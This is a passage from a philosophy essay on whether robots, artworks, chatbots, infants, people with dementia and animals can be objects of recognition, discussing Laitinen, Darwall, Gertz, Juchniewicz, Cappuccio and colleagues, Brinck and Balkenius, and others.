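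Laitinen (2012), in *Misrecognition, Misrecognition, and Fallibility*, sorts failures of recognition between persons by where they go wrong, and his categories also fit artworks. A removal man who throws a crated painting into his van because he thinks the crate holds blankets has missed a fact. A curator who leaves a quilt in the damp because she can't believe needlework is art accepts that art needs care but applies that principle with bias. A vandal who slashes a painting may know exactly what he is cutting and not care. Laitinen thinks a person finds a failure to care more insulting than a failure to notice. A painting cannot feel insulted, so failures to recognize artworks can't be ranked this way.

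A painting also cannot complain about how it is treated. Laitinen regards people's feelings of misrecognition as important evidence but not as authoritative, since people can expect too much or too little. He concludes that a response can be a mistake only if there is a correct response, whether or not anyone knows what it is. People have to work out the correct response to a painting without the evidence of a victim's feelings, so they probably rely more on experts and on rules about handling. Laitinen also recommends public rules for dealings between citizens, because individuals are fallible and biased. But part of his argument, taken from the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, is that people need to see that others are treating them as equals, and a painting has no such need.

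Unit 4 requires less of the staff. It has a load limit, its wheels wear down, and its sensors stop working if someone drapes a sheet over them. The staff regard it adequately if they use it for what it can do, don't overload it, charge and service it, and keep its sensors clear. Their reasons for doing so depend on what people want from the machine. If the hospital stops needing deliveries, nobody has a reason to replace the worn wheels, whereas the museum should protect the still life even in a year when no one comes to see it.

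The two objects also differ in how replaceable they are. The hospital can swap unit 4 for an identical machine and lose nothing. If the museum swapped the still life for a perfect copy, it would lose the object that the painter worked on. Laitinen's reason not to destroy valuable objects also applies to a working robot, because a useful thing has value, but only to the extent that the robot is useful. An engineer overestimates a broken delivery robot if he keeps it in a climate-controlled room because he thinks it would be wrong to scrap it, unless it has some other value, such as being the first of its kind.

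### Darwall's recognition respect

Stephen Darwall had described a similar attitude, which he called recognition respect, more than thirty years earlier in *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977). Having recognition respect for something means giving due weight to some fact about it when deciding what to do. Darwall contrasts this with appraisal respect, a favourable judgement of someone's character or of how well she does something. A chess player may think little of his opponent's game or morals and still refuse to cheat him, because the opponent is a person. Facts about many kinds of things can deserve weight, so people can have recognition respect for the law, for example, as well as for persons.

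Darwall's notion and adequate regard often coincide. Neither requires the object to notice anything, and on both accounts it is a mistake to give a feature too much or too little weight. Laitinen counts giving features their due weight in practical reasoning as one form of adequate regard, which is nearly Darwall's definition. For example, a mover who reads "oil painting" on a crate and drives more slowly because of it meets both standards.

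Laitinen's adequate regard is broader than Darwall's recognition respect, which corresponds only to the part of adequate regard that concerns deliberation. Adequate regard also includes immediate feelings, so a man who is moved by a song may be responding to it adequately even if he has nothing to decide. It includes esteem for merit as well, which Darwall would classify as appraisal respect when its object is a person.

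Darwall also defines a narrower, moral form of recognition respect, which applies to facts that people must weigh correctly to avoid acting wrongly. One such fact is that unit 4 is carrying insulin. If a porter knows this and parks the cabinet in a store room to save himself a walk, he acts wrongly, but the duty he breaks is indirect because he owes it to the patient.

### Whether the wide sense is empty

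If recognition is any response that a feature calls for, then a cyclist who swerves round a puddle recognizes the puddle, and a cook who turns down the heat under the milk recognizes the milk. "Recognition" then seems to be another word for responding correctly to reasons, which philosophers can discuss without it. The objection is especially awkward in the case of robots. A porter who already knows that robot unit 4 needs charging learns nothing from being told that charging it is a way of recognizing it, and he may wrongly think that the robot has gained something.

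Laitinen concedes that a narrower definition is likely to be more informative, but replies that the narrow views pick out different things. For Kantians, recognition is mutual respect, and for followers of Durkheim it may be esteem for people's contributions to society. Philosophers influenced by the ethics of care focus on concern for the vulnerable, while writers on multiculturalism focus on cultural difference. Someone who accepts each of these as one kind of recognition is close to accepting the broad view, and can still study one kind at a time. This is a good reply to the complaint about usefulness, but it doesn't show what the broad sense excludes. Every kind on the list also concerns persons, so combining them does not extend recognition to delivery robots.

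A better reply is that people respond correctly to many reasons without recognizing anything. In his 2012 article, Laitinen holds that misrecognition violates demands rooted in the features of whoever is misrecognized. He points out that other demands, such as the demand to bring about as much value as possible, need not be rooted in anyone's features. Suppose the museum's director sells the still life to buy two better paintings. The gain for the town may be a good reason for the sale, but it isn't a feature of the still life. A student who accepts a proof also responds correctly to reasons, but Laitinen, in his essay on Ricoeur, takes recognition to be primarily about persons and objects, not propositions. *Interpersonal Recognition and Responsiveness to Relevant Differences* also treats acknowledging reasons and values as a precondition of recognizing persons, which implies that the two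 are distinct.

The difference is clearest when recognition conflicts with what a person has most reason to do. In *On the Ambivalence of Recognition*, Laitinen argues that adequate recognition honours what is valuable rather than producing as much value as possible. A doctor who kills a healthy man to save five patients with his organs fails to respect him, even though more people survive. In a note, Laitinen says that if someone ought, all things considered, to produce the better outcome even though this disrespects a person, doing so would still be misrecognition, though perhaps excusable. A person can therefore misrecognize someone by responding correctly to the balance of her reasons.

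The same can happen with things. Suppose a snowstorm traps a woman and her child in a hut, and she burns a fine painting from the wall to keep the child alive. She does what she should, but she destroys something she also had a reason to protect. If she had burnt old newspapers, there would be nothing to regret. The wide concept of recognition explains this difference, while a concept that covered only whether her choice was right overall would not.

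The puddle is still a problem, because its wetness is a feature of the puddle and gives the cyclist a reason to swerve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recognition also requires a positive evaluation. This condition would exclude the puddle, which the cyclist does not evaluate positively. Laitinen might worry that it also excludes punishment, since he thinks a just punishment can be adequate recognition of a criminal. But on the Hegelian theory he mentions, punishing someone respects him as responsible for what he did, so the condition need not exclude punishment. With this condition added, recognition in the wide sense means responding to something in the way its own valuable features call for. That is still broad, but it is not the same as responding correctly to reasons.

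Laitinen's 2012 article also suggests a way to unify the broad sense. Disrespect can damage the victim's relation to herself, and Laitinen leaves open for further study whether mistreatment follows the same pattern. If every way of wronging people does, misrecognition in the broad sense is a single phenomenon and not just a collection of wrongs. The suggestion cannot help with paintings or robots, because they have no self-respect to damage. Anyone who thinks people can recognize such things has to appeal to their valuable features alone and accept that this recognition lacks what makes recognition so important to persons.

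Those features may be enough for a painting. Attending to a painting and protecting it are different from using it, and people can fail to do either while getting everything they want from it. A dealer, for example, may sell the still life at a large profit without ever really looking at it. For unit 4, whose value lies in its use, adequate regard and sensible use are nearly the same. The objection that the wide sense of recognition is empty therefore fails against the concept in general, but it nearly succeeds for ordinary robots.

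## The view that robots can be recognized because of how people meet them

Juchniewicz recounts that American soldiers in Iraq treated bomb-disposal robots as "buddies" and members of the team. They gave some of the robots names and badges and held funerals for others, and some soldiers risked their lives to rescue one. Adequate regard for useful equipment would seem to require little more than keeping it in repair. If full recognition holds only between beings with minds, the soldiers either made a mistake or were doing something other than recognizing the robots. Several philosophers think we should start instead with what happens when a person meets a machine, whatever does or doesn't go on inside it.

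### A comrade that only has to seem conscious

The philosopher Nolen Gertz argues that people can recognize robots in a sense close to Hegel's. In his 2016 chapter *The Master/iSlave Dialectic*, he used soldiers and their robots to illustrate the claim that to recognize others, human or technological, is to recognize ourselves. He developed this into a longer argument in a 2018 article. Juchniewicz presents that argument in order to revise it.

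Gertz's argument begins with the first moment of Hegel's story, in which one self-conscious being confronts another. At that moment, Gertz says, the other only has to "appear to be a consciousness". He admits that this is "a seemingly illicit move". Since a robot has no life to lose, he replaces Hegel's fight to the death with an idea from Honneth, who considers the reference to death unnecessary. For Honneth, the other's resistance makes an attacker see him as someone with moral claims, and Gertz thinks that some technologies can be morally vulnerable in the same way.

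The last step concerns solidarity, which for Honneth involves esteem for what other people contribute through their work. A soldier who used to walk up to bombs now watches a robot do it, and he sees that they have the same function. In recognizing the robot, he learns more about his own position than about the robot. Gertz concludes that solidarity supports a political demand that the military treat its members, human or robotic, as worthy of respect rather than replacement.

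An appearance of consciousness may be enough to start Hegel's process, but it can't complete it. Juchniewicz has a similar doubt, and Higgins's reading of Hegel explains what would be missing. Higgins takes Hegel to mean that people become aware of their own autonomy by challenging the autonomy of others and being challenged in return. A soldier can project a good deal onto a robot, but the robot will never dispute his view of himself. The borrowing from Honneth has a related problem. Honneth says that resistance makes the attacker aware that the other came with normative expectations. A robot has no such expectations, so one that is hard to break can at most give the false impression that it does.

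The argument from solidarity is no stronger, because the army sends the robot instead of a soldier so that nobody dies if the bomb goes off. It treats the robot as replaceable because the soldier is not, so he has little reason to feel insulted. Juchniewicz adds that Honneth's solidarity exists between people who already recognize each other as bearers of rights, so Gertz would first have to show that robots are persons.

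Solidarity can also exclude people. In *The Intimacies of Soldier-Robot Relations and the Making of Remote Warfare*, Hoijtink and Tröstl describe soldiers at a test site in Arizona watching a demining robot modelled on a stick insect. It loses a leg to each mine it finds, until it is dragging itself forward on its last leg. Hoijtink and Tröstl contrast people's empathy for such machines with the dehumanization of local populations that, in their view, makes remote warfare possible. The robot shares the soldiers' role and a villager near the minefield doesn't, so if shared roles showed who was worthy of respect, the robot would have the better claim. Gertz can reply that there are other grounds for respect, but one of them would then have to explain why the villager comes first, and that ground is unlikely to favour the robot.

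### The cash machine

Juchniewicz's own objection to Gertz is that it would be going too far to say people should respect cash machines for taking over the work of bank clerks. Nobody is likely to bond with a cash machine enough to risk their life for it. She thinks the soldiers' attachment may have other causes, such as stress, loneliness or respect for equipment that protects them.

Gertz might reply that the example should be about the clerk rather than the customer, since the clerk shares a role with the cash machine and may well see in it what the bank thinks of her work. But she is more likely to resent the machine than to defend it. If the soldier feels differently, it is probably because the robot goes into danger in his place, and not just because it has the same function.

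Juchniewicz proposes replacing solidarity with vulnerability and resistance. She starts from Rousseau's claim that people have a natural aversion, prior to reason, to seeing any other being suffer or perish. She takes "any other being" to leave room for machines, although Rousseau's French is *tout être sensible*, any sentient being, which leaves much less room. Robots are vulnerable in that people can destroy them, and they resist in that destroying them takes violence. She grants that human vulnerability is different, since it comes from having a body that can feel pain and from having to live among other people. But a robot's vulnerability and resistance still arouse real emotions and affect how people act. She thinks this, together with Laitinen's adequate regard, is enough for one-sided recognition.

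This view is attractive partly because it doesn't make the soldiers look foolish. Juchniewicz says they can care about a machine while knowing that it doesn't have the kind of life they have.

The cash machine passes Juchniewicz's test at least as well as the robot does. Manufacturers build cash machines to withstand thieves, though a very violent attack can break one open. If vulnerability and resistance were enough, people would have as much reason to recognize the cash machine as they have to recognize the robot. Juchniewicz could answer that people feel nothing toward cash machines. But then the case for recognition rests on people's feelings, and vulnerability and resistance only help to explain why people sometimes have them.

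She sets aside whether technology ought to evoke such emotions and judges them by their moral effects, not by whether what they rest on is true. This makes it hard for her to rely on Laitinen, who counts a response as adequate only if some feature of the thing warrants it. A driver who weeps over a scratched bumper has a genuine emotion, which may even make him drive more carefully, but it isn't adequate in Laitinen's sense because nothing about the bumper warrants it.

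Feelings can be good evidence about their objects. When a dog whimpers and its owner feels pity, the pity is a fair sign that the dog is in pain, because whimpering tends to go with pain. The soldiers in Arizona may pity a robot that has only one leg left, but they are responding to its limp, and the robot limps without being in pain. A designer could remove most of their pity by giving the robot wheels, and the robot would be no better off.

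A robot's effects on people give others reasons to act. If a squad is mourning its robot, the commander shouldn't throw the wreck into a skip in front of them. But he owes this to the soldiers, so his duty regarding the robot is indirect, and he would have the same kind of duty if they were mourning a flag.

Juchniewicz also mentions a more promising ground, that regard for a machine can express respect for what it makes possible, including the protection of human life. A bomb-disposal robot protects life, so a soldier who repairs it carefully, and keeps its battered shell when it is past repair, is responding to facts about it. But he gives those facts too much weight if he runs through gunfire to fetch it when there is a spare at the base.

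### A servant that never objects

Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, rely more openly on the effects on people. They argue that social robots, those designed to interact with people as companions or partners, deserve moral consideration, though they accept that today's robots are not sentient and have neither dignity nor rights. They also think no robot in present society could pass the philosopher Robert Sparrow's test for robot personhood, which is whether anyone would put the preservation of a robot before the rights of a human being. The soldiers in Iraq don't refute this, since they risked only their own lives.

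Half of Cappuccio and colleagues' argument is that people who abuse robots may develop vices, an idea from virtue ethics. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh had objected that this gives no way to tell which things people should treat well. If abusing a robot is a vice, why not abusing a car or a character in a computer game? Cappuccio and colleagues use recognition to answer him. A social robot's behavior encourages its user to see it as a social partner, and the robot acts as though it saw the user as one too. They call this relationship pseudo-recognition, because the user does nearly all the recognizing. But the user's responses are real, and they become habits if repeated often enough.

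Cappuccio and colleagues worry most that people will pick up the habits of a master. Owning an obedient robot gives someone authority over a seemingly intelligent agent without requiring wisdom or experience. The robot makes him feel that he matters, and it doesn't judge him or object to how he speaks to it. He may come to expect the same service from people. They extend the worry to digital assistants such as Alexa and Siri, which some commentators accuse of spoiling children.

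Hegel's master got no satisfaction from his slave's recognition, but Cappuccio and colleagues expect the owner of a robot to enjoy his position. They suspect that robots could corrupt their owners more than human slaves would, since a human slave should at least make the master feel questioned. Whether robot owners would be satisfied or bored is an empirical question, and Cappuccio and colleagues concede that evidence about moral corruption is sparse and systematic long-term studies are lacking. In a remark that gives Hegel some support, the philosopher Ingar Brinck and the cognitive scientist Christian Balkenius report that people's interest in emotionally expressive robots fades when the exchange of emotions leads to nothing else.

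Cappuccio and colleagues argue that ordering a robot about may affect how its owner treats the people he works with, even if he knows that the robot isn't a person. They say that moral habits form largely without reflection, and that knowing the truth about a robot doesn't stop someone from practising contempt on it. They also warn that suppressing the friendly feelings that robots arouse might blunt a person's empathy in general.

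Two of their examples show what the argument can and can't establish. In the first, they don't blame a worker for feeling no empathy when he kicks walking robots to test their balance, since he has never had a social relationship with these machines. In the second, a child's parents can no longer afford to maintain her robot dog, and they part with it gently, perhaps holding a funeral. The robot dog and one of the kicked robots could be the same model, with the same capacities. Whatever the parents owe, they can hardly owe it to the dog, and it seems much more natural to say they owe it to their daughter.

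The authors write that obligations involving robots are not necessarily obligations towards them. Yet they also want to credit social robots as "moral patients", a term that philosophers generally use for beings that can be wronged. Their argument supports the first claim but not the second. It gives people a reason to be careful with robots, but that reason depends on robots' effect on people's character and would disappear if robots turned out to have no such effect.

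In *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, Sparrow agrees that viciousness towards robots is real viciousness, but sees no reason to praise anyone for being kind to them. Cappuccio and colleagues think that robots offer opportunities to cultivate virtues as well as vices. The two views may be compatible, because Sparrow is asking what conduct reveals about a person, while Cappuccio and colleagues are mostly asking how conduct affects the person. Kindness to a robot might be good practice without deserving praise.

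*Sympathy for Dolores* ends with a problem it doesn't claim to solve. Companies make robots seem like people and then sell them as things to own and command. Children and patients might not trust less lifelike robots, and owners who were encouraged to care about their robots would find it hard to dispose of them. A solution might require a new concept of recognition that allows people both to use robots and to respect them.

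Cappuccio, in *Virtuous social robots, value creation, and social recognition theory*, compares robots to works of art, which exist for more than use. He proposes that designers give each robot a personality that reflects its history with its owner, and the ability to decline some requests. The personality would make a difference because, unlike unit 4, a robot shaped by ten years in one household would be as hard to replace as a family album. The ability to decline requests achieves less. It might well keep the owner from becoming a tyrant, but it gives him no reason to defer to the robot unless the robot has wishes.

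### Recognition at a narrow doorway

For Gertz, Juchniewicz, and Cappuccio and colleagues, recognition depends mostly on what the human does. Brinck and Balkenius (2018), in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a kind of recognition to which the robot also contributes. Their motive is partly ethical. They think designers exploit people's openness by giving robots cute faces and simulated emotions, which can leave people dependent on something that doesn't care about them. They propose a "deflationary" form of recognition that doesn't require emotional investment.

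Suppose the hospital has given unit 4 better software, and a porter meets it at a narrow doorway. Each has to identify the other, which here means picking out features that help to predict what the other will do. The porter sees the cabinet slow down, and the cabinet's sensors register a man walking towards the door and looking at it. Either can also draw on previous encounters or on the other's role. Each then has to confirm the identification to the other, with a greeting or even a slight change of course.

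According to Brinck and Balkenius, mutual recognition exists once one party shows that the other can influence its behaviour. When the porter leans to the left, unit 4 shifts to the right, and he speeds up because it has made room. The final step is turn-taking, in which the two settle who leads and who follows as they go along. By then, explaining either one's movements requires mentioning the other's.

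Some robots that look polite don't meet these conditions. If unit 4 stops for people only because they are obstacles, it would stop for a chair too. A robot that greets everyone because a greeting comes next in its script doesn't qualify either, unless the greeting helps start something the robot and the person will do together. In 2018, Brinck and Balkenius knew of no robot that fully met their requirements, although they thought all the necessary behaviour was achievable.

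Brinck and Balkenius concede that robots can't do what many philosophers expect of a recognizer. For Robert Brandom, recognizing someone means taking her to have responsibilities and authority, and others require an ability to give reasons. But when two people carry a sofa downstairs, they mostly adjust to each other's grip and pace without giving reasons. Brinck and Balkenius think this kind of recognition depends on perception, movement, and tacit patterns that people acquire very early in life. It makes the parties equal only with respect to a task, as the porter and unit 4 are at getting through a doorway, or a jogger and a robot trainer would be at keeping pace.

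Ikäheimo asked whether robots could be subjects of recognition as well as its objects. In this sense they could, so thin recognition need not be one-sided. When the hospital registers unit 4 or a nurse identifies it, the robot does nothing in return, but at the doorway it has to respond to the porter's response to it. This is a behavioural counterpart of the mutuality requirement, in which adjusting to the other replaces having beliefs about the other. This mutual adjustment can fail, for instance if the porter assumes that unit 4 has noticed him and walks into it.

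It is less clear that the robot's half of the exchange counts as recognition. Brinck and Balkenius claim that even the simplest mutual recognition is normative, because the participants prepare for each other's next move instead of only reacting to the last one. If preparing means predicting and making room, software can do it. Two delivery robots could then recognize each other in an empty corridor, which sounds odd but may be acceptable for so thin a sense of recognition. If preparing means holding the other participant to their part, and being let down when they fail to do it, a robot needs more of a mind than the deflationary account provides. Brinck and Balkenius say that recognition changes what the human expects of the robot, from a prediction to something more like a demand. They don't attribute demands to the robot, so perhaps only the porter's half of the exchange is normative.

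Being equal at a task also works better in some activities than in others. *Robot Rulez!?*, a paper about robots in social practices, distinguishes loose practices from rigid ones and warns that robots may make the loose ones too rigid. A tea break, unlike getting through a doorway, has no fixed aim. A nurse who starts complaining about the rota can turn it into a union meeting, and a robot would need to do far more than take turns to keep up with her.

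### Neither persons nor mere things

Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel apply the idea of starting from the encounter to moral standing. In *Towards a social-relational approach*, Coeckelbergh argues that people don't need to be certain of a robot's real features to decide how to treat it. They should go by its features as they experience them within a concrete relationship and its social setting. Gunkel likewise challenges traditional notions of rights and personhood. Both accept limits, and Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Three Responses to Anthropomorphism in Social Robotics*, looks for a path between "naïve instrumentalism" and "uncritical posthumanism". They claim more than Brinck and Balkenius, who don't discuss what people owe robots. Cappuccio and colleagues accept that relationships can justify some moral consideration but don't see why they should justify rights. A more serious worry is that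 appearances depend on designers and on prejudice. The soldiers' relationships led them to favour the robot over the villager, and anyone who holds a relational theory needs a way to say that this was wrong.

Laitinen claims that a fully "personifying" stance towards robots is a category mistake. A category mistake treats something as belonging to a kind it doesn't belong to, as when someone asks what the number seven weighs. Laitinen does allow as-if treatment, which Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, in which people predict what a thing will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that on Dennett's account someone can take this stance without believing that the robot really has beliefs. A soldier who says that the robot "wants" to turn left has therefore made no mistake, and one who calls it his buddy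 may not have made one either. Datteri also notes that few studies of human-robot interaction explicitly examine whether people believe that robots really have minds. It is therefore hard to say how common the mistake is.

Laitinen's objection is strongest against Gertz, who wants the military to respect robots as members. It is much weaker against Juchniewicz and against Brinck and Balkenius, because they don't ask anyone to regard a robot as a person.

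Laitinen himself suggests that social robots form a new category, with a vaguely defined "social grammar" and genuine normative expectations. An expectation is normative when people hold someone to it and don't just predict it. If a rehabilitation robot asks a patient how her knee feels and rolls away before she can answer, she will probably feel that it should have waited. But it isn't obvious whom she is holding to this standard. If it is the robot, she seems to be personifying it after all. If it is the robot's makers, her expectation is genuine but doesn't require a new category, since people also expect the makers of kettles to do their job properly.

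His account of praise from machines is easier to accept. He thinks that robots can send real "recognitive messages" without being recognizers. When the robot tells the patient that she walked ten metres further than yesterday, it gives her the kind of feedback a tape measure could give, but it simulates recognition when it adds that she did well. She can enjoy hearing this without being deceived, as long as she doesn't think that the robot admires her. *Demands of Dignity* (2019) considers similar questions about the care of older people, and examines how care with robots can recognize them as vulnerable and autonomous.

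Chatbots are a difficult case for all these views, because they can seem more like someone than a bomb-disposal robot does and have no body to rescue. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared that the company's language model LaMDA was a sentient person who should have rights. Nyholm et al. (2023) report in *Social Robots and Society* that some commentators thought the published conversations showed only that such systems would increasingly be able to deceive or confuse people. LaMDA clearly appeared to Lemoine to be a consciousness. If recognition requires only that the other appear this way, it is hard to explain what he and his critics disagreed about.

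Another reason Juchniewicz's account has trouble with chatbots is that strong feelings can evidently arise without the material resistance that Juchniewicz considers important. Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, mentions that in 2023, after an update, users of the companion app Replika felt as though they had lost their best friend. The update showed that a chatbot is vulnerable, but nobody had to use violence to change it.

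Brinck and Balkenius leave chatbots out because they base mutual recognition on face-to-face encounters between physically present parties. But a chatbot does take turns with its user, and what the user writes influences what it writes next. Strasser's proposal fits this case better. She calls exchanges with language models "quasi-social" because they are more than tool use but less than full social interaction. She models them on the joint action of an adult and a small child, who contribute unequal abilities. Each partner has to anticipate what the other will do, but in the most minimal case only the human has any sense of commitment.

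Strasser doubts that a new category such as Laitinen's would help, because three categories would create two sets of borderline cases instead of one. She prefers a scale that runs from using tools, through dealings with machines, animals and infants, to dealings between adults. Laitinen can accept borderline cases, since he says that his category has vague limits. The drawback of a single scale is that it suggests a machine could move towards full recognition just by becoming a better conversation partner. On Ikäheimo's theory, love responds to a person's concern for how her own life goes, and a chatbot could get better at answering every year without having any such concern.

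## Infants, people with dementia and animals as test cases

Unit 4 has no experiences and can't regard anyone as a person, so we can't tell from its case which of these keeps it outside full recognition. Newborn babies, people with advanced dementia and dogs have experiences, but they can't recognize others in the full sense, or can do so only in part. If full recognition fits any of them, the robot's inability to recognize anyone can't be enough to exclude it. These cases also help settle whether the restrictive and wide views disagree about more than the meaning of a word.

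### Whether the dispute is verbal

One way to test whether Ikäheimo and Laitinen disagree about more than the word "recognition" is to imagine them discussing the museum's still life without it. Both could say that the painting has value, that its value supports claims about how to treat it, and that the restorer who brightens the colours ignores some of those claims. Ikäheimo would have called accepting the claims acknowledgement, while Laitinen would have called it recognizing the painting. Nothing else seems to divide them here. Both would also have the staff charge unit 4 without expecting anyone to feel grateful to it.

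Ikäheimo once wrote that he was "somewhat hesitant, at the moment" to adopt Laitinen's value-based model, and that he wanted to avoid difficult questions about how values relate to reasons and norms. But he denied that recognition directly creates the value of anything. Someone who thought it did would disagree with Laitinen about, for example, whether a painting nobody cares for has any value.

The disagreement is harder to dismiss as verbal when the thing to be recognized has a mind. Laitinen and Pirhonen (2018), in *Ten forms of recognition and misrecognition in long-term care for older people*, describe nurses who turn a bedridden resident to change his diaper and talk to each other as if he were not there. The nurses may be doing the job competently and causing him no pain, but Laitinen and Pirhonen count their behaviour as a failure to recognize him as a person. A theorist who thinks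 that people can recognize only those who recognize them in return has to say that, if the resident can no longer recognize the nurses, they withheld nothing he could have received. She can still criticise them for bad manners, for example, but not for failing to recognize him. The two sides would disagree even if they stopped using the word "recognition", because they disagree about what the man can complain of.

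### How recognition can begin with infants

Parents talk to a newborn and leave pauses for answers that she can't yet give. Ikäheimo and many others think that such treatment helps to make her a person. Yet according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ikäheimo's definition requires the recognized person to judge that the recognizer can confer recognition, and a newborn can't judge that. If her parents' attention is therefore not recognition, she would have to be able to recognize others before anyone could give her the recognition that makes people able to do so.

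Laitinen (2002), in *Interpersonal recognition*, framed the underlying question as whether recognition is a response to value that already exists or a precondition of personhood, in which case someone isn't a person until others have recognized her. He took due recognition to be a response to value, and denied that recognition is the source of all reasons.

His later work gives a moral argument for this order. If people had moral claims only once others recognized them, a society that consistently refused to recognize one race would not wrong the people of that race, because they would have no claims to violate. Laitinen (2007), in *Sorting Out Aspects of Personhood*, concludes that the basic claims must rest on a person's capacities, such as self-consciousness and reasoning, and that recognition responds to those claims. He still thinks nobody is fully a person without recognition, but that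 someone who lacks it has a claim to it.

A baby doesn't have these capacities yet, so Laitinen applies the same sequence twice, first to the baby as a potential person and then as an actual one. The baby's potential to develop the capacities gives other people reasons not to harm her and to do their share in her upbringing. Their share may depend on whether they are her parents, her neighbours or strangers on another continent. By responding to these reasons, they recognize her as a potential person, which helps her to acquire the capacities. Once she has them, she has the claims of an actual person, and others can recognize her as one. The account isn't circular, because recognizing her as a potential person doesn't require capacities that she could only get through recognition. Ikäheimo's appeal to potentials, which Moyar reports, is similar.

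Laitinen illustrates the answer's limit with a prince, who is a potential king but doesn't have a king's rights. Similarly, a baby's potential for judgement gives her parents a reason to teach her to judge, but no reason to consult her about her vaccinations. On Ikäheimo's definition, nobody can fittingly respect a newborn yet, because she has no judgements to take seriously. Love seems to fit her better, since she can already be comfortable or miserable.

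Potential also doesn't explain much of what parents owe a baby. Suppose a baby has an illness that will kill her within a week. Her parents hold her and try to ease her pain, although she won't live long enough to learn to reason. It would be odd to call their love misplaced, or to say they are preparing her for a life she won't have. They are responding to how she feels now, and they would have the same reason to ease her pain if she had never had the potential to reason.

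### Machines that might become persons

If a potential person can be an object of recognition, perhaps a machine can too. Laitinen allows that persons needn't be living things, and in a note he imagines someone whose organs are replaced one at a time with artificial ones. If a machine can be a person, it can presumably also be a potential person.

Unit 4 doesn't qualify, because the potential would have to be its own. Engineers might be able to replace its software and sensors until they had something that made demands of its own, but they might do the same with parts from the lift. A sculptor can make a block of marble into a statue, but nobody thinks the block is entitled to be sculpted. A baby needs a great deal of help, but with ordinary food and company she develops her own capacities. Unit 4 also wouldn't qualify just because other robots one day became persons.

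A machine that learns would be a better candidate. Suppose a laboratory has built a system that starts with hardly any abilities. Every earlier copy has spent five years in a family and come to understand what the others expected of it, dispute some of their demands and worry about its future. A new copy in its first week would have a potential much like a baby's. Anyone who thinks a baby has claims because of its potential alone should grant the copy similar claims. These would be limited, like the claims of a prince who is not yet king, so they would give the family a reason to talk to the machine but no reason to let it overrule them.

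The copy might still feel nothing in its first week. If someone switched it off for good then, it would have no point of view from which this could be bad. The closest human case is a foetus that doesn't yet have the brain structures for consciousness. Laitinen says such cases need detailed arguments of their own. People who disagree about the foetus would probably disagree about the machine for similar reasons.

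Relying on potential alone can also lead to strange priorities. Mordacci (2021), in *Respect Beyond Persons*, reports Peter Markie's view that the duty of respect depends on moral potential, which Markie thinks justifies privileging infants, embryos and severely disabled people over animals. By the same reasoning, the copy that feels nothing would take priority over a dog in pain. It is easier to believe that potential is only one of the things that matter, though someone could accept this ranking.

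### People with dementia

A woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease is losing the capacities that a baby is gaining, so her potential can't explain why others should recognize her. Laitinen and Pirhonen think being a human person is itself a ground for recognition as a person, whatever someone's cognitive abilities.

Under what Laitinen and Pirhonen call the strict conception, which requires mutuality, a nurse gives a resident due recognition only if the resident understands that the nurse recognizes her, sees the nurse as a competent recognizer and values the recognition. Cognitive impairment is the most common reason for getting a place in a Finnish sheltered home, so the strict conception may exclude most residents. Laitinen and Pirhonen therefore apply the broader conception of adequate regard to these residents, but allow that the strict one may hold for people without impairments.

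This compromise considerably weakens the mutuality requirement. If the requirement applies only to people who can meet it, it describes how recognition works between competent adults and is no longer a condition on recognition in general. Its defenders could refuse the compromise and say that residents who cannot meet it should receive kindness instead. But this would mean that a nurse who has greeted the same woman by name every morning for six years stopped recognizing her when the woman could no longer understand the greeting, even if the nurse's attitude never changed. It seems better to say that the nurse continued to recognize the woman, who became less able to receive that recognition.

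Even that ability may not disappear all at once. Laitinen and Pirhonen have seen hurried nurses make residents with memory disorders anxious, and they suggest that such residents may sense recognition or misrecognition emotionally. They also describe four women with cognitive disabilities talking around a table. The women took turns, nodded and made sounds of agreement, though each was talking about something different. These examples are illustrations in a theoretical paper, so they are weak evidence about dementia in general, but they suggest that people can keep responding to one another when they can no longer judge what the others say.

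Dementia affects respect more than love or gratitude. Laitinen and Pirhonen hold that the demand to respect someone's dignity doesn't come in degrees, though the capacity for self-determination does. If a care-home resident refuses her pills and can explain why, the staff may try to persuade her, but she has a right to make her own mistakes. If she can no longer deliberate and spits them out, she may just dislike the taste, and getting her to take them can be a way of taking responsibility for her. On Ikäheimo's narrower definition of respect, the staff may then have no judgement of hers to respect. They can still care, for her own sake, about how she feels, and people can be grateful for what she did for them before she was ill.

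It is less clear why her being human should matter. Laitinen had earlier set out the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true:

1. All human beings have equal moral status.
2. Moral status depends on having the capacities that make someone a person.
3. Some human beings don't have them.

Laitinen proposed changing the claim about capacities so that moral status depends on a suitable relation to them. Having the capacities is one such relation, and others may include having had them or belonging to a species whose normal members have them. He points out that lacking these capacities is a loss for a human being but not for a frog, which can live a full frog's life without them. He leaves open whether this is enough to ground equal status, and a sceptic could say that a loss calls for sympathy or help but doesn't establish equality.

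Most people with dementia also have a past as persons, and staff can learn from it how to treat them. Laitinen and Pirhonen describe a resident who could no longer communicate with the nurses. Her daughter had told them many times that her mother drank only from a glass, because she wanted to see what was in it. The nurses usually brought a red plastic mug, and she did not drink from it. They could not have learned about her preference for a glass just from knowing that she was human.

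Unlike the woman, Unit 4 has never had a person's capacities. But if having once had those capacities is enough for her, it would be hard to explain why it isn't enough for a machine that had been a person for twenty years and then lost its reasoning.

### Dogs, chimpanzees and a houseplant

A healthy adult dog is not a potential person and has never been one, so the case for recognizing it has to rest on what it is like now. In *Recognizing Animals*, Dayton Martindale (2025) argues that recognition should take account of a being's distinct way of life and whether it is sentient, meaning that things can feel good or bad to it.

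Martindale imagines someone who goes on a long holiday and forgets to arrange water for her cat and her houseplant. Both need water and die slowly. But the cat also wants water, and it may search the house for damp surfaces, claw at the door and perhaps feel abandoned. A theory of recognition based only on needs and interests, which the cat and the plant share, can't explain what makes the cat's death so much worse. Martindale thinks David Schlosberg's account has this fault, because it leaves out psychology in order to cover ecosystems as well as animals.

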